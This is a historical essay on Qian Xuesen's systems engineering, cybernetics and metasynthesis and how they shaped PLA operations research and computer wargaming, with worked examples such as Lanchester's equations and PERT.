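# Qian Xuesen's metasynthesis and the Chinese systems-engineering roots of human-machine decision-making in the PLA

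## Who was Qian Xuesen, and how did systems engineering reach China's military?

Metasynthesis is a method for making decisions too complicated for any one specialist or computer model, such as how to conduct a war or manage a national economy. A panel of experts offers its judgements, analysts turn these into computer models and test them, and the results go back to the panel for another round, with people in charge throughout. The Chinese aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen (1911–2009), the technical head of China's early missile programme, proposed the method in 1990. Researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, now write a good deal about decisions that commanders and AI systems make jointly, and they use some of Qian's vocabulary. It is less clear how much of their thinking comes from him. Many of Qian's own ideas came from organising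 thousands of people to build a working missile.

Systems engineering means planning and managing a complex undertaking as a whole, so that its parts serve the overall goal. In a missile, a heavier warhead needs more thrust, more thrust strains the engine, and a stronger engine adds weight, so designers have to settle all of these together. Operations research is the use of mathematics and data to compare ways of carrying out an operation. In the Second World War, for example, British scientists worked out the depth at which an aircraft's depth charge should explode to have the best chance of sinking a submarine. Cybernetics, named by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback, in which a device measures the result of its own action, compares it with the intended result, and corrects the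 difference, as a thermostat does with heat and a guided missile with its course. Writers on Qian often conflate the three fields, as he sometimes did himself, but they serve different purposes, and he learned them at different points in his life.

### From Caltech to *Engineering Cybernetics*

Qian left for the United States in 1935 on a scholarship and soon joined Theodore von Kármán's aeronautics laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. The laboratory received heavy military funding during the war, and Qian came to work on planning as well as rockets. Palladium's *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics* (2022), a critical essay on Qian's influence, describes his part in *Toward New Horizons*, a classified report that forecast air warfare decades ahead for the US Army Air Forces. He also sat on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board and consulted on the Manhattan Project.

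In *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics*, the Peking University media historian Wang Hongzhe emphasizes this advisory work, arguing that it introduced Qian to military operations research and showed him that strategic planning needed social scientists as well as mathematicians. This is an inference about Qian's thinking, though his later choice of staff fits it.

In the summer of 1950, FBI agents visited Qian over suspected Communist ties. He resigned and prepared to return to China, but immigration officials detained him. He could not leave the United States for five years, and he spent much of that time writing *Engineering Cybernetics*. Song and Lü (2025), in *Historical Enlightenment and Practical Significance of Qian Xuesen's Systems Engineering Thought*, quote him as saying he changed subject because he believed that China would one day get back on its feet and would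 then need the newest science to industrialise quickly. A Chinese magazine printed that explanation in 1957, when a patriotic motive was the prudent one to give, so he may also have had other reasons. He was shut out of secret work, and control theory was a subject he could work on at home.

Qian's book came out in 1954. *Qian Xuesen and Engineering Cybernetics* (Zheng, 2001) quotes its preface, in which Qian said he wanted to "organize the design principles used in engineering practice into a discipline". An engineer who had solved a problem in one field could then recognise it in another. Most of the chapters cover increasingly difficult feedback devices, up to rocket guidance, where the designer calculates the path the rocket should follow and the guidance system corrects small departures from it. All of this requires the designer to have equations for the thing being controlled.

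Qian began chapter 15, "Optimalizing Control", by acknowledging that, until then, the properties of the system "were always assumed to be known" (reproduced in Gao (2016), *Erratum to: Engineering Cybernetics*). In practice, they can change unpredictably. For example, engine wear or ice on a wing can change which setting works best.

His answer was a controller that searches for the best setting. Suppose an engine's output *y* peaks at some setting *x*₀, so that near the peak *y* = *M* − *k*(*x* − *x*₀)². The controller has no values for *M*, *k* or *x*₀. It moves *x* steadily in one direction and records the highest output so far. When the output has dropped by a fixed amount *c* below that record, the controller reverses direction, passes back over the peak and repeats the process on the other side. The setting ends up swinging between *x*₀ − √(*c*/*k*) and *x*₀ + √(*c*/*k*), and this range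 follows the peak if it drifts.

Because of this search, the engine spends most of its time slightly off the best setting, so its output averages *c*/3 below the maximum. A designer can reduce the loss by choosing a smaller *c*, but random noise in the measurements will then trigger false reversals. One later chapter covers machines that change their own settings until they find a stable one, and another shows how to get dependable results from undependable components by duplicating them.

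By 1954 Qian had thought hard about how to act without a reliable model. His solution works only when there is a single quantity to measure and errors do little harm, because the controller finds that quantity's peak by overshooting it. A commander has no single measure of how well a war is going and cannot lose small battles on purpose to learn what works best.

### Operations research for a planned economy

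The United States let Qian go in 1955 in exchange for eleven captured airmen. (According to Palladium, Chinese forces had captured them, while Wang Hongzhe writes that North Korean forces had.) On the steamship home, Qian talked with Xu Guozhi, a mathematician also returning to China, about combining operations research with the socialist planned economy. Qian thought mathematics had brought the Americans rapid advances in military logistics during the war, and he reasoned that a country that already planned its whole economy should have even more use for it.

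He and Xu set up China's first operations research group in 1956, inside the Institute of Mechanics that Qian had founded at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The mathematician Hua Luogeng, who had heard Wiener lecture in Beijing in the 1930s, started a second group in 1958, which absorbed the first in 1960. Military work began the same year, when Qian founded a Combat Research Department within the Defence Ministry's Fifth Academy, which developed China's missiles. Wang Hongzhe counts the department as the country's first centre for military operations research. In 1962 Qian recruited Guan Zhaozhi and Song Jian, a young specialist back from the Soviet Union, to set up a cybernetics laboratory. The laboratory drew a third of its scholars from the sciences, a third from engineering and a third from the social sciences. This mixture was unusual for the time, and Wang traces it to Qian's years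 with the US Air Force.

The first attempt to apply these ideas outside the laboratory went badly. In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of crash industrialisation and collective farming, Qian published an article on the future of agriculture. He forecast weather modification, algae farming and better use of solar energy, and he drew farming as one system running from sunlight to food and clothing. Newspapers then printed an excerpt about yields still being far from their ideal peak, and used it to press local officials for more. Famine followed the campaign. Palladium treats the excerpt as a distortion and holds that Qian, at the centre, did not know what was happening in the villages. Even on that generous reading, he had drawn a system without any way of learning how its parts were behaving, the kind of feedback failure his own book was about.

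### How the missile programme was run

The Defence Ministry founded the Fifth Academy in October 1956 to develop missiles, with Qian as its president. Its engineers copied a Soviet rocket, at first with help from Soviet specialists, and flew the copy in November 1960, three months after Moscow withdrew the specialists. According to Jiang (2025), in *Qian Xuesen and Development and Testing of Chinese Missile Nuclear Weapons*, the academy had by then learned how to manufacture a missile but not how to design one. The first missile it designed itself, the Dongfeng-2 (DF-2), was a modified version of the Soviet model and failed on its first flight on 21 March 1962.

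The designers found two main causes. The engine's structure was too weak, and nobody had thought through the design of the missile as a whole. Stronger metal would fix the first problem. To fix the second, Qian wanted to change how the academy worked, and he pressed for a stronger overall design department and the adoption of systems engineering.

The overall design department was a standing body of broadly trained engineers that served as the chief designer's office. Qian raised its status and gave it the job of settling disputes between teams. He, Xu Guozhi and a younger colleague, Wang Shouyun, later set down its working rules in a newspaper article of September 1978. The department's staff generally did not design components. Their first rule was to treat the missile as part of a larger system, such as the country's whole nuclear force, and to derive its requirements from what that system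 needed. Their second was to derive each subsystem's requirements from the needs of the missile. The engine team, for example, was not to build the best possible engine if a simpler one made a better missile. Under the third rule, when two subsystems conflicted, or a subsystem conflicted with the whole, the department chose the solution that best served overall coordination, and either the subsystem teams or the department carried it out.

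An episode from 1965 illustrates why someone needed authority over all the teams. The academy's engineers were preparing a longer-range version of their missile, the DF-2A, to carry an atomic warhead, which a different ministry was building under tighter secrecy. The missile designers were allowed to learn almost nothing about the bomb, though they could tell its designers everything about the missile, and they worried that it would not fit. Qian took the problem to the leadership, which let a joint team cross the secrecy barrier. Fourteen missile engineers travelled to the bomb makers' base in Qinghai that summer and saw the actual warhead. They only had to move some cables to make it fit, with 10 millimetres to spare all round.

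Qian also changed how the academy was organised. It had grouped its branches by speciality, with one for missile bodies and engines and another for guidance, so every missile required constant negotiation between them. In September 1963, on his advice, the academy regrouped them by product, with one branch for surface-to-surface missiles, another for surface-to-air missiles and a third for coastal-defence missiles.

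Authority in this structure was divided between a technical line and an administrative line. The chief designer and the design staff formed the technical line, which decided what the missile should be. Dispatch offices at the academy's headquarters and in each branch formed the administrative line, which scheduled the work from the common plan and called the designers together when tasks conflicted. An engineer could thus overrule a colleague's design without also having to find the workshop time to change it. Jiang reports that the Seventh Ministry of Machine Building, which took over the missile programme in 1965, kept both lines for its rocket and spacecraft work.

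The dispatchers worked from a plan based on an American method, the Programme Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), which the US Navy devised in the late 1950s for its submarine-launched Polaris missile. The planner lists every task and notes which tasks have to finish before others can start. The people responsible for each task give an optimistic (*a*), a most likely (*m*) and a pessimistic (*b*) estimate of how long it will take, and the planner enters the weighted average, (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. If a team thinks an engine redesign will probably take 6 months, but could take as few as 4 or as many as 14, the entry is 7. The planner then adds up the times along every chain of dependent tasks. The longest chain, called the critical path, sets the earliest possible launch date. If the engine chain takes 12 months and the guidance chain takes 9, the guidance team has 3 months of slack, and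 speeding up its work would not bring the launch forward.

In 1962 Qian told his staff that systems engineering was a management method called PERT, which the Americans had developed from Polaris, and that they should adopt it in their own work. Jiang takes the remark from a biography of the missile designer Xie Guangxuan published half a century later, in 2015, but what the academy did next supports it. The overall design department of its first branch translated and circulated papers on PERT, and the designers drew up a flow chart of the DF-2 redesign as their shared plan. Qian's remark blurs scheduling with design. PERT can identify the task that is holding up a launch, but it cannot show whether the missile's design is sound, which was for the overall design department to judge.

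The academy also drew lessons from the failed launch that owed less to American influence. It divided missile development into fixed stages and listed 19 ground tests, 17 of which had to come before any test launch. The list followed Qian's principle that engineers should solve on the ground whatever problems they could solve there. The redesigned DF-2 flew successfully on 29 June 1964.

Qian also set up ways to consult experts. In February 1962, before the failed launch, he started a science and technology committee with 16 specialist groups, each planning research in its own field. When the leadership wanted a long-term missile plan in 1965, he led a broad discussion among the engineers, visited their workplaces and checked their calculations himself. The discussion produced a programme for four types of missile in eight years. Specialists had argued their views with calculations and a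 senior figure had drawn them together, which is probably the closest thing in his missile years to the expert panels he proposed much later.

Qian also presented numbers to political leaders. A week before the DF-2A successfully carried a live nuclear warhead across north-west China in October 1966, Premier Zhou Enlai questioned him about safety. Qian replied that the chance of the missile crashing in the Liuyuan area, on its route, was six in 100,000, and that this was safer than the airliner Zhou had taken to Africa. The figure must cover only a crash in that area, because one of the DF-2A's first eight test flights had failed outright. The comparison with an airliner was reassuring but not very informative.

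### The article of September 1978

Qian published little during the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political upheaval that began in 1966. By 1978 the leadership under Deng Xiaoping was calling scientists back to work while cutting the defence budget, and defence scientists had to show they could be useful outside defence. On 27 September that year the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* published "The Technology of Organisational Management: Systems Engineering", by Qian, Xu Guozhi and Wang Shouyun.

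They began with scale, writing that the Manhattan Project had employed 15,000 people and Apollo, the American Moon-landing programme, 420,000. (The first figure is far too low for the Manhattan Project's whole workforce, which passed 100,000.) No chief engineer can master every speciality in a project that large or find the time to coordinate it, so an organisation has to replace the single commander. In China, they explained, that organisation was the overall design department.

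PERT did reach China, as the translated papers show. Apollo had barely started in 1962, so it cannot have shaped that year's reforms. The article uses Apollo and the Manhattan Project mainly as evidence that the problem was universal. Qian may have learned something about large organisations from his wartime consulting, but the article is based on his experience in China. Song and Lü likewise find that its core comes from the lessons of China's own missile and space work, with American, Japanese and German research management as further material. They also connect it to *Engineering Cybernetics*, but that connection looks weaker to me than the one to the missile programme, because the book deals with devices and the article with people.

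In the article, the three defined a system as an organic whole with a specific function, made up of interacting and interdependent parts, and itself part of a larger system. *Overview of Systems Theory*, a chapter in a recent management textbook from Tsinghua University Press, still repeats this definition almost word for word. The article's example was a strategic missile. Its body, warhead, engine and guidance are subsystems, and the missile in turn belongs to a nuclear force that may also include submarines and bombers.

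The definition applies to more than machines, since a factory, an army or a ministry also has interdependent parts and a function. Qian and his co-authors explicitly described systems engineering as a scientific method for organising the planning, design, manufacture, testing and use of systems of every kind. According to Palladium, Qian wanted to use it to regulate industrial and agricultural production across the country.

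An army may well be a system in the article's sense, but that does not mean the methods that produced the DF-2 will work on it. The missile engineers had an agreed goal, could test parts on a bench, and could see clearly from a launch whether they had succeeded. Jiang, who admires Qian, accepts a similar limit on state-led mobilisation, which suits large engineering projects with clear scientific principles and goals but shows no such advantage in basic research, where the prospects are uncertain.

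Population policy soon tested the wider claim. Song Jian, by now Qian's closest protégé, modelled China's population on the Seventh Ministry's computers and arrived at a target of 700 million people, which required limiting every woman to one child. According to Palladium, Song, Qian and their colleagues took the plan to state planners, and the one-child policy began in 1980. Enforcement varied widely between provinces and was often brutal, and families hid children from the registers. The model did not account well for how officials and parents would respond to the target. The birth rate had also been falling for years before the policy began.

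The article ended by pointing out that applying systems engineering would take "incredibly powerful computers", and that China had only a handful. The defence industry, particularly the Seventh Ministry, had both the computers and people who knew how to use them. In 1979 Qian made his case to the PLA.

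## How did Qian want the PLA to use computers in planning war?

On 24 July 1979, Qian gave staff at PLA headquarters a speech titled "Military Systems Engineering", his name for systems engineering and operations research applied to command, planning, logistics and weapons development. He had been lecturing on operations research and systems engineering in Beijing, Chengdu, Kunming and Changsha since the spring of 1978, but the headquarters staff were better placed to act on his advice. They planned operations for an army that had fought a costly border war with Vietnam a few months earlier and had neglected professional staff work for much of Mao's rule.

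### The army he was talking to

According to War on the Rocks' *The People's Liberation Army on Wargaming*, Mao feared that professional officers might become a power base able to resist the Party and would reach conclusions that contradicted its ideology. Military education suffered for most of his time in power, and many academies closed during the Cultural Revolution. It is unclear whether the PLA held wargames in those ten years or, if it did, who ran them.

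The fear of unwelcome conclusions matters to Qian's proposal because a staff officer who compares plans honestly will sometimes find that the leadership's favourite does worse than another, and under Mao it could be unwise to report that.

The PLA also had no European-style wargaming tradition to revive. In the 1820s the Prussian army took up *Kriegsspiel*, in which officers moved pieces over a map and settled each fight with dice and tables of results. Western armies used its descendants to train officers and test plans for the next two centuries. In a chapter on American and Chinese computer wargames, Hsieh Pei-shiue (2023) of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research argues that the PLA's work on simulating combat grew out of operations research because the PLA had little of this experience.

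Deng Xiaoping was already trying to reform the army's headquarters. In December 1977 he reminded the Party's Military Commission of the plan it had discussed in 1975, to reorganise and restaff the army's leading bodies before turning to its technical equipment (*Speech At a Plenary Meeting of the Military Commission*). The academies reopened, but at first they could offer officers only a rudimentary education, so probably few of the people Qian hoped to interest in mathematical models knew much mathematics.

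### What the speech proposed

Qian argued that command needs a view of the whole. A division that attacks a day early may win its own battle but expose its neighbour. Headquarters staff have to prevent this by fitting together the plans of infantry, artillery, air and supply officers, who each know their own part best. The overall design department did similar work for missiles.

Officers of Qian's generation would have recognised the principle, since Mao had written in 1936 that whoever holds overall command must attend above all to the situation as a whole. Qian added that a staff could calculate much of that situation. To make this possible, he proposed new staff posts, the systematic collection of combat data, and research bodies and courses on the subject.

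The proposals depended on one another. Analysts needed posts in a headquarters so that they had a commander to advise, and they needed records of losses, rates of fire and speeds of march for their calculations. Without courses to train more analysts, the army would soon run out of them.

Qian wanted the PLA to use computers to simulate battles. He described battle simulation (his translation of *zuozhan moni*, the mathematical or computer modelling of combat) as, in effect, a "battle laboratory" where staff could try out a strategy or plan under controlled conditions, look for its faults, predict its effects and assess the weapons it relied on. They might also discover new ways of fighting. Simulation would test a war plan roughly as ground tests had tested the DF-2. However, unlike a ground test, which uses the real engine, a simulated battle contains only what people choose to put into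 it.

### The bodies that followed

The PLA acted on much of this within seven years. The General Staff set up an operations analysis office in 1980. Specialists formed a professional committee on military systems engineering in 1981, which later published a journal. The Beijing Systems Engineering Research Institute opened in 1986. A generation of officers also began to study the subject. One of them, Hu Xiaofeng, was an early student in the Systems Engineering and Mathematics Department associated with Qian and later ran the PLA's main wargaming effort.

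Qian shares the credit with several other people who already favoured this direction, though he had more standing with the leadership than almost any other scientist. War on the Rocks dates the first Chinese research structure for analysing operational plans to 1979, the year of the speech, and describes it as applying lessons from industry to military problems. The defence industry also started a journal on command, control and simulation that year. In the same period, Deng's reforms gave the academies the job of providing analysis for the PLA as well as training its officers.

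The PLA continued to study the subject. The front matter of the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the PLA's top research institution for military theory, lists a new textbook on military operations research and a volume on combat modelling and simulation among the academy's other theoretical works.

Combat data was the hardest of Qian's requests to meet. The PLA has not fought a large war since 1979, and Hsieh considers its lack of data from real combat a lasting disadvantage against the US military.

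### A battle in two equations

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known mathematical model of combat during the First World War. Liu Ta-sheng's *Mathematical Models and Simulation Methods Review in Analytical Computer Wargaming* (2024) still includes his equations among the field's basic tools. They are simple enough to work by hand, and they show why Qian did not think mathematics alone was enough to plan a war.

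Suppose a Blue force and a Red force are shooting at each other. Let *B* and *R* be the number of weapons each side still has. One Blue weapon destroys *b* Red weapons an hour on average, and one Red weapon destroys *r* Blue weapons an hour. Each side then loses weapons at a rate that depends on how many the enemy has left:

d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*rR*

Multiplying the first equation by *rR* and the second by *bB* makes both right-hand sides −*brBR*. The left-hand sides are therefore equal, which means that *bB*² − *rR*² stays constant during the battle. Blue wins if this value is positive at the start, and Red wins if it is negative.

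For example, Blue starts with 1,000 weapons and Red with 800. A hundred Blue weapons destroy one Red weapon an hour, so *b* is 0.01. Red's weapons are twice as effective, so *r* is 0.02. Blue's term, *bB*², is 0.01 × 1,000², or 10,000. Red's term, *rR*², is 0.02 × 800², or 12,800, so Red wins. When Blue has nothing left, *rR*² must equal the difference of 2,800, which leaves Red with √(2,800/0.02), or about 374, weapons.

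Now let *r* be 0.015. Red's weapons are still 50% more effective than Blue's, but Red's term falls to 9,600. Blue's term is larger by 400, so Blue wins with √(400/0.01) = 200 weapons left. Only the estimate of *r* has changed, and the armies are the same size as before.

This result is called the square law because a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each weapon times the square of the number of weapons. Red has four-fifths as many weapons as Blue, so each has to be (1,000/800)², or about 1.56, times as effective for Red to break even. Red therefore breaks even at *r* = 0.0156. At 0.015 Blue wins with 200 weapons left, and at 0.016 Red wins with about 122, so an analyst who cannot tell those two values apart cannot predict the winner.

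The law also gives a mathematical reason for concentrating forces. With *r* at 0.015, Red loses to Blue's whole army but wins if it can fight that army in two halves of 500, one after the other. The first half contributes only 0.01 × 500² = 2,500 to Blue's side, and Red beats it with about 688 weapons left. Red then beats the second half with about 554 left. Somebody has to think of dividing Blue's army and then enter the two fights into the model separately.

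### Where the number comes from

Range tests can supply part of *r*. Engineers can measure how often a gun fires, how often it hits a target of a given size at a given distance, and how often a hit destroys the target. Suppose these multiply to 0.05 kills an hour for a gun with a clear shot. In hilly country, only some guns will have one. Red wins if 40 per cent of its guns can see an enemy, which makes *r* 0.02, but loses if only 30 per cent can, which makes *r* 0.015. Range tests can't determine that percentage, but an artillery officer who knows the ground and has watched crews under fire might make a decent guess.

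Analysts still face this difficulty if they measure small fights and scale up the results. The US National Academies give the example of using a detailed simulation of a company's battle to set the loss rates in a model of a larger battle. A company may take heavy losses in a short battle, but it spends most of its time out of battle, so that loss rate would be far too high for a whole campaign. To correct it, analysts must estimate how often companies on each side will get into such fights, which is itself a judgement about how the campaign will go.

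Running the battle many times does not help much either. A model like Lanchester's gives the same answer every time from the same inputs. Analysts often prefer the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer simulates the battle hundreds or thousands of times with random draws for hits and misses, then reports the averages and the spread around them. This improves on a single answer, which hides the role of luck in war. But the computer draws its hits from probabilities that someone has supplied, and if those are wrong, a thousand runs will give a precise but wrong average.

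Wang Shouyun, one of Qian's co-authors on the 1978 article, worked on this problem in battle simulation. He and Qian called their modelling method "half-empirical, half-theoretical". The modeller begins with a hypothesis drawn from experience, which may be a guess or an expert's judgement about how the fighting works. Nobody can prove the hypothesis rigorously, but analysts can check it against whatever data exist. The conclusions are also half-empirical and half-theoretical, however much mathematics the modeller uses to reach them.

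In the Blue and Red battle, the theory is the pair of equations, and the experience is the officer's estimate that 40 per cent of the guns have a clear shot. The computer works out the result and the officer reviews it. Suppose Red is attacking uphill, and the model leaves it with 374 weapons. The officer may object that attackers in the open lose more than that. The analysts then decide which number to change, and probably raise *b*, the rate at which Blue's dug-in guns destroy Red's. With *b* at 0.013, Blue's term is 13,000 against Red's 12,800, so the winner changes again, from Red to Blue. If records exist of a similar assault, the analysts can compare the new figure with them and rerun the model.

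In Qian's approach to war planning, the correction comes from an officer's opinion of whether a simulated result looks right, whereas the self-correcting controller in *Engineering Cybernetics* measured an engine's real output.

Qian's defence was that every model of war involves judgement. A modeller who concentrates on the logic of the equations can easily lose track of what their terms mean in practice, and produce a model that looks very theoretical but is far-fetched. Qian thought it more honest to admit from the start that the theory was inadequate and to ask experienced people for help.

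GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, came to a similar view at about the same time. In 1980 it examined how the Pentagon used mathematics to decide what ground and tactical air forces it needed. It wrote that this work required expert judgement, empirical data and a quantitative theory of combat as well as a combat model, and it called the scientific understanding of how effective conventional forces are "relatively primitive". *The Base of Sand Problem*, a paper by Davis and Blumenthal for the research organisation RAND, warned that American combat models rested on weak foundations. It was first circulated to senior defence officials in 1990. The US military was richer than the PLA and had far more computers, but it had not solved the shortage of theory that Qian and Wang were trying to work around.

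### The trouble with judgement

If the outcome depends on a number that someone has to judge, that person can also choose the outcome. An analyst whose commander wants to hear that Red will win need only change *r* from 0.015 to 0.016, and no range data could show that the change was dishonest. The analyst may not even realize they are doing it. People tend to look harder for mistakes in results they dislike, so if they keep correcting a model until it looks right, its results may end up matching the expectations of whoever decides what looks right.

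This is a serious objection to the half-empirical method, and seems especially so in an army whose founder had worried about officers reaching the wrong conclusions. The missile programme offers no reassurance, because a war plan may go thirty years without a test as clear as a launch.

Qian and Wang's method calls for checking the model against past battles. Researchers have fitted versions of Lanchester's equations to records of the 1944 Ardennes campaign, but they had to add terms to get a good fit, for instance to allow for pauses in which neither side attacks. A model that needs new terms to match a well-known battle may well need others for the next one. Researchers can use past battles to rule out absurd values of *r*, but probably not to distinguish 0.015 from 0.016.

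A more modest safeguard is to report the whole range. An analyst who thinks *r* is between 0.015 and 0.02 can tell the commander that Red wins if *r* is above 0.0156, and that the plan therefore depends on about a third of Red's guns having a clear shot. The commander can then question that assumption or send someone to check whether the hills block the guns. This is more useful than a forecast of 374 survivors, and harder to skew towards a preferred answer.

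Skilled people can also get more out of a crude model than its equations suggest. The National Academies note that models of head-on attrition tend to treat manoeuvre simplistically, although an army can win by leaving its enemy hopelessly out of position. They say a skilled user can represent many of the effects of manoeuvre even in an old-fashioned model, much as the example above did by splitting Blue's army in two, but that the results in practice are often less impressive. This partly supports Qian and Wang. Their method depends on the skill of the officers taking part, and the PLA of 1979 had few with the right training.

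### From equations to wargames

The PLA's early simulations did not give commanders the view of the whole that Qian had asked for. According to Hsieh, operations research was suited to studying how well parts of a weapon worked, or how one weapon or small group would fare against another. Analysts could lose sight of the whole, and their tools did little to train commanders or to develop ideas for joint operations, in which the army, navy and air force fight together.

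The Americans had run into a similar problem earlier. After operations research disappointed them in Vietnam, they turned back to wargames with human players, and in 1980 the Pentagon hired designers of commercial board games, among them James Dunnigan, to help rebuild its tools. The General Staff in Beijing opened its operations analysis office the same year, so China was building up its mathematical methods while the US military was trying to restore the role of human players.

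The Gulf War of 1991 persuaded the PLA that it had been preparing for the wrong kind of war, and during the 1990s its academies and regional headquarters produced computer wargames such as "Joint 99" and "Red Star System". War on the Rocks quotes a Chinese complaint that "leaders don't trust it", and that offices did not know the software and units did not want it. Programmers and officers coordinated badly and had not settled which of them should be in charge. Several centres built overlapping systems with little in common. Chinese writers also conceded that the results of earlier games had been scripted or influenced by subjective assessments, a practical example of the objection to the half-empirical method.

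In 1997 the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, reportedly ordered Hu Xiaofeng's transfer to the National Defense University to take over computer wargaming. Senior leaders had noticed him partly because of his background in systems engineering. He and his team visited several military regions, interviewed hundreds of officers and wrote more than ten million lines of code. Through the interviews, they gathered experienced judgement on a large scale before putting it into a model, much as Qian and Wang had recommended, though it is hard to know whether Hu was following them or doing what any sensible designer would do. His "Whetstone" series, for training commanders at the campaign level, appeared in the early 2000s. He later designed a strategic series, "Absolute Victory", which covered economics and politics as well as fighting.

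Hsieh thinks two developments abroad convinced Beijing that it needed a computer wargame of its own. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the US military rehearsed in a large computer wargame, Internal Look, and the invasion went broadly as the game had suggested. Taiwan acquired an American theatre-level wargame in the same year. China's National Defense University received the task of building a system in 2007, reportedly had a prototype by the end of 2010, tested it in a Jinan Military Region exercise in June 2011 and announced success in 2014. Chinese reports called this the country's first military-grade computer wargame, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier Whetstone series unless that series counted only as a training model.

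Hu's generation of games partly addressed the charge of bias. When a game showed heavy casualties, the organisers could show the players the algorithms behind the figure. This is better than a verdict from a senior umpire, because a player who disagrees can point to a particular number. But the number may still be wrong, and the method works only if a junior officer feels able to question it in front of the people who chose it.

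Outsiders can do the same when modellers publish their work. A team at the North University of China, whose students had won the national wargaming contest six times in a row, used a commercial Chinese wargame called Mozi to simulate land-based ballistic missiles attacking an American aircraft carrier group. The team published the study in 2023 with statistics from many random runs. According to Hsieh, the scenario's settings were plainly unreasonable, and one could get close to the published result only by assuming conditions extremely unfavourable to the US side. Hsieh works for an institute set up by Taiwan's government, which has its own reasons to doubt such a result. But the complaint is about specific assumptions in a published scenario, and other modellers can check them.

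## Why did Qian think computers alone could not handle a war or a society?

The PLA's first modellers could blame poor simulations on thin combat data and slow computers, but Qian came to believe that good data and fast computers would not be enough. In January 1990 he, Yu Jingyuan and Dai Ruwei published a paper in *Ziran Zazhi*, a Chinese journal unrelated to the British *Nature*. Its title translates as "A New Field of Science: Open Complex Giant Systems and Their Methodology", and an English version followed in 1993.

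Both co-authors had long worked with Qian's ideas. Dai, a specialist in pattern recognition (programming machines to identify things such as handwritten characters), had translated *Engineering Cybernetics* into Chinese in the 1950s. Yu had worked with Song Jian on the population projections that preceded the one-child policy. In *Formation and Development of Social Intelligence Science* (2011), Dai connects the paper with a seminar on systems theory that Qian started in Beijing in January 1986 and attended until 1992. Dai writes that for quite some time after the paper came out, people did not understand what an open complex giant system was.

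### A ladder of systems

Qian, Yu and Dai sorted systems by the number and variety of their parts and the complexity of the relations between them. They argued that analysts need to change methods as these increase.

| Kind of system | What it consists of | Example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A few parts with plain relations | A measuring instrument | Model each part and combine the models |
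| Large | Dozens or hundreds of parts | A factory | The same, with a large computer |
| Simple giant | Vast numbers of parts, but few kinds | A laser | Statistics over all the parts |
| Complex giant | Vast numbers of many kinds, in several levels | A living body, if one could seal it off | No established theory |
| Open complex giant | The same, exchanging matter, energy or information with its surroundings | A society | Metasynthesis |

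An engineer models an instrument or a factory by writing equations for its parts from known laws and joining them according to how the parts connect. Miao Dongsheng, a philosopher of science at Renmin University, calls this direct synthesis in his essay *The Difficult Problems and Breakthrough Points of Systems Science*, written around 2000. The missile designers worked in roughly this way.

Direct synthesis does not work for a laser, because no computer can follow every atom. The physicist Hermann Haken showed that a few quantities describing the atoms' collective behaviour are enough, and the chemist Ilya Prigogine did something similar for chemical reactions that settle into patterns. In both cases the parts are lifeless and much alike, so analysts can use probability theory to get from the small scale to the large. Miao says this fails for a complex giant system because analysts can hardly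 model even one of its parts and have no statistical method for getting from the parts to the whole.

The category of complex giant systems that are not open is nearly empty, since bodies, brains, landscapes and societies all exchange something with their surroundings. It may be left over from an earlier stage of Qian's thinking. *The Formation of the Concept “Open Complex Giant System”* (2004) traces how he moved, through lectures and letters, from "giant system" to "complex giant system" and then to "open complex giant system".

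### Why the usual methods fail

Qian's argument begins with the people who make up a society. A valve responds to the same pressure in the same way every time, but a person remembers the last occasion, anticipates the next one, and may act early, act late or pretend. Qian and his co-authors called a society "open" partly because its members keep learning from new information.

If the parts of a system learn, the relations between them change too. A supplier who has been cheated asks for payment in advance, and an officer whose warnings are ignored stops sending them. A correct map of a society's connections may therefore be wrong a year later.

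This makes it risky to break the system into pieces. Reductionism explains a whole through its parts, and Dai complains that researchers who follow it work down into ever finer detail and then cannot get back to explaining the whole. The one-child projections are an example from Yu's own field, because studying birth rates alone could not have shown how parents and local officials would respond to the policy. Qian did not want to abandon analysis altogether. In the late 1970s he had described his systems theory as uniting reductionism with holism, the study of wholes as wholes.

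Averaging over the parts can mislead for a different reason, which is that the parts influence one another. Suppose 10,000 soldiers come under shellfire and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding position. If each soldier decides alone, about 9,000 will hold. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that figure, is √(10,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 30, so a planner can rely on 9,000. But soldiers watch one another. If the correlation between any two soldiers' decisions is just 0.1, the standard deviation becomes 30 × √(1 + 9,999 × 0.1), or about 950, which means that thousands run on some days and almost nobody does on others.

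Haken's theory works for a laser, whose atoms also influence one another, because the way they do so does not change. Among soldiers, the correlation might rise to 0.5 after a rumour and fall close to zero after good training. The planner would have to predict these changes, which depend on what the soldiers will come to believe.

Qian, Yu and Dai thought game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on an opponent's choices, had the right framework for studying society, but they argued that in its existing state it simplified people too much. Suppose Red can attack in the north or the south, and Blue can defend only one of them. In the north, Red's chance of success is 20 per cent if Blue defends there and 80 per cent if not. In the south, the figures are 40 and 60 per cent. In the solution, Red attacks in the north one time in four, at random, and Blue defends each place half the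 time. Red then succeeds half the time, and neither side can do better by changing its plan alone.

The solution is exact, but it assumes that both sides know all four percentages, agree that there are only two places to attack, and follow the mathematics. Blue's commander may defend the north because he once lost a battle there. Red may find a third route. The criticism was somewhat dated by 1990, because game theorists had begun to address some of these problems, for example with games in which players do not know each other's aims. But a person still has to supply the list of options.

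The three authors made a similar objection to system dynamics, a simulation method developed by Jay Forrester at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In system dynamics, a computer uses a set of equations to trace flows of money, goods or people. The modeller has to specify in advance how people will behave. For example, a rule that a battalion retreats after losing 30 per cent of its strength fails if the battalion has some reason to stay.

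Qian and his co-authors concluded that the method itself must include human judgement, with experts proposing and correcting the models in repeated rounds. The abstract of the English version, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Methodology for the Study of Open Complex Giant System*, calls this "the only feasible alternative" to reductionism.

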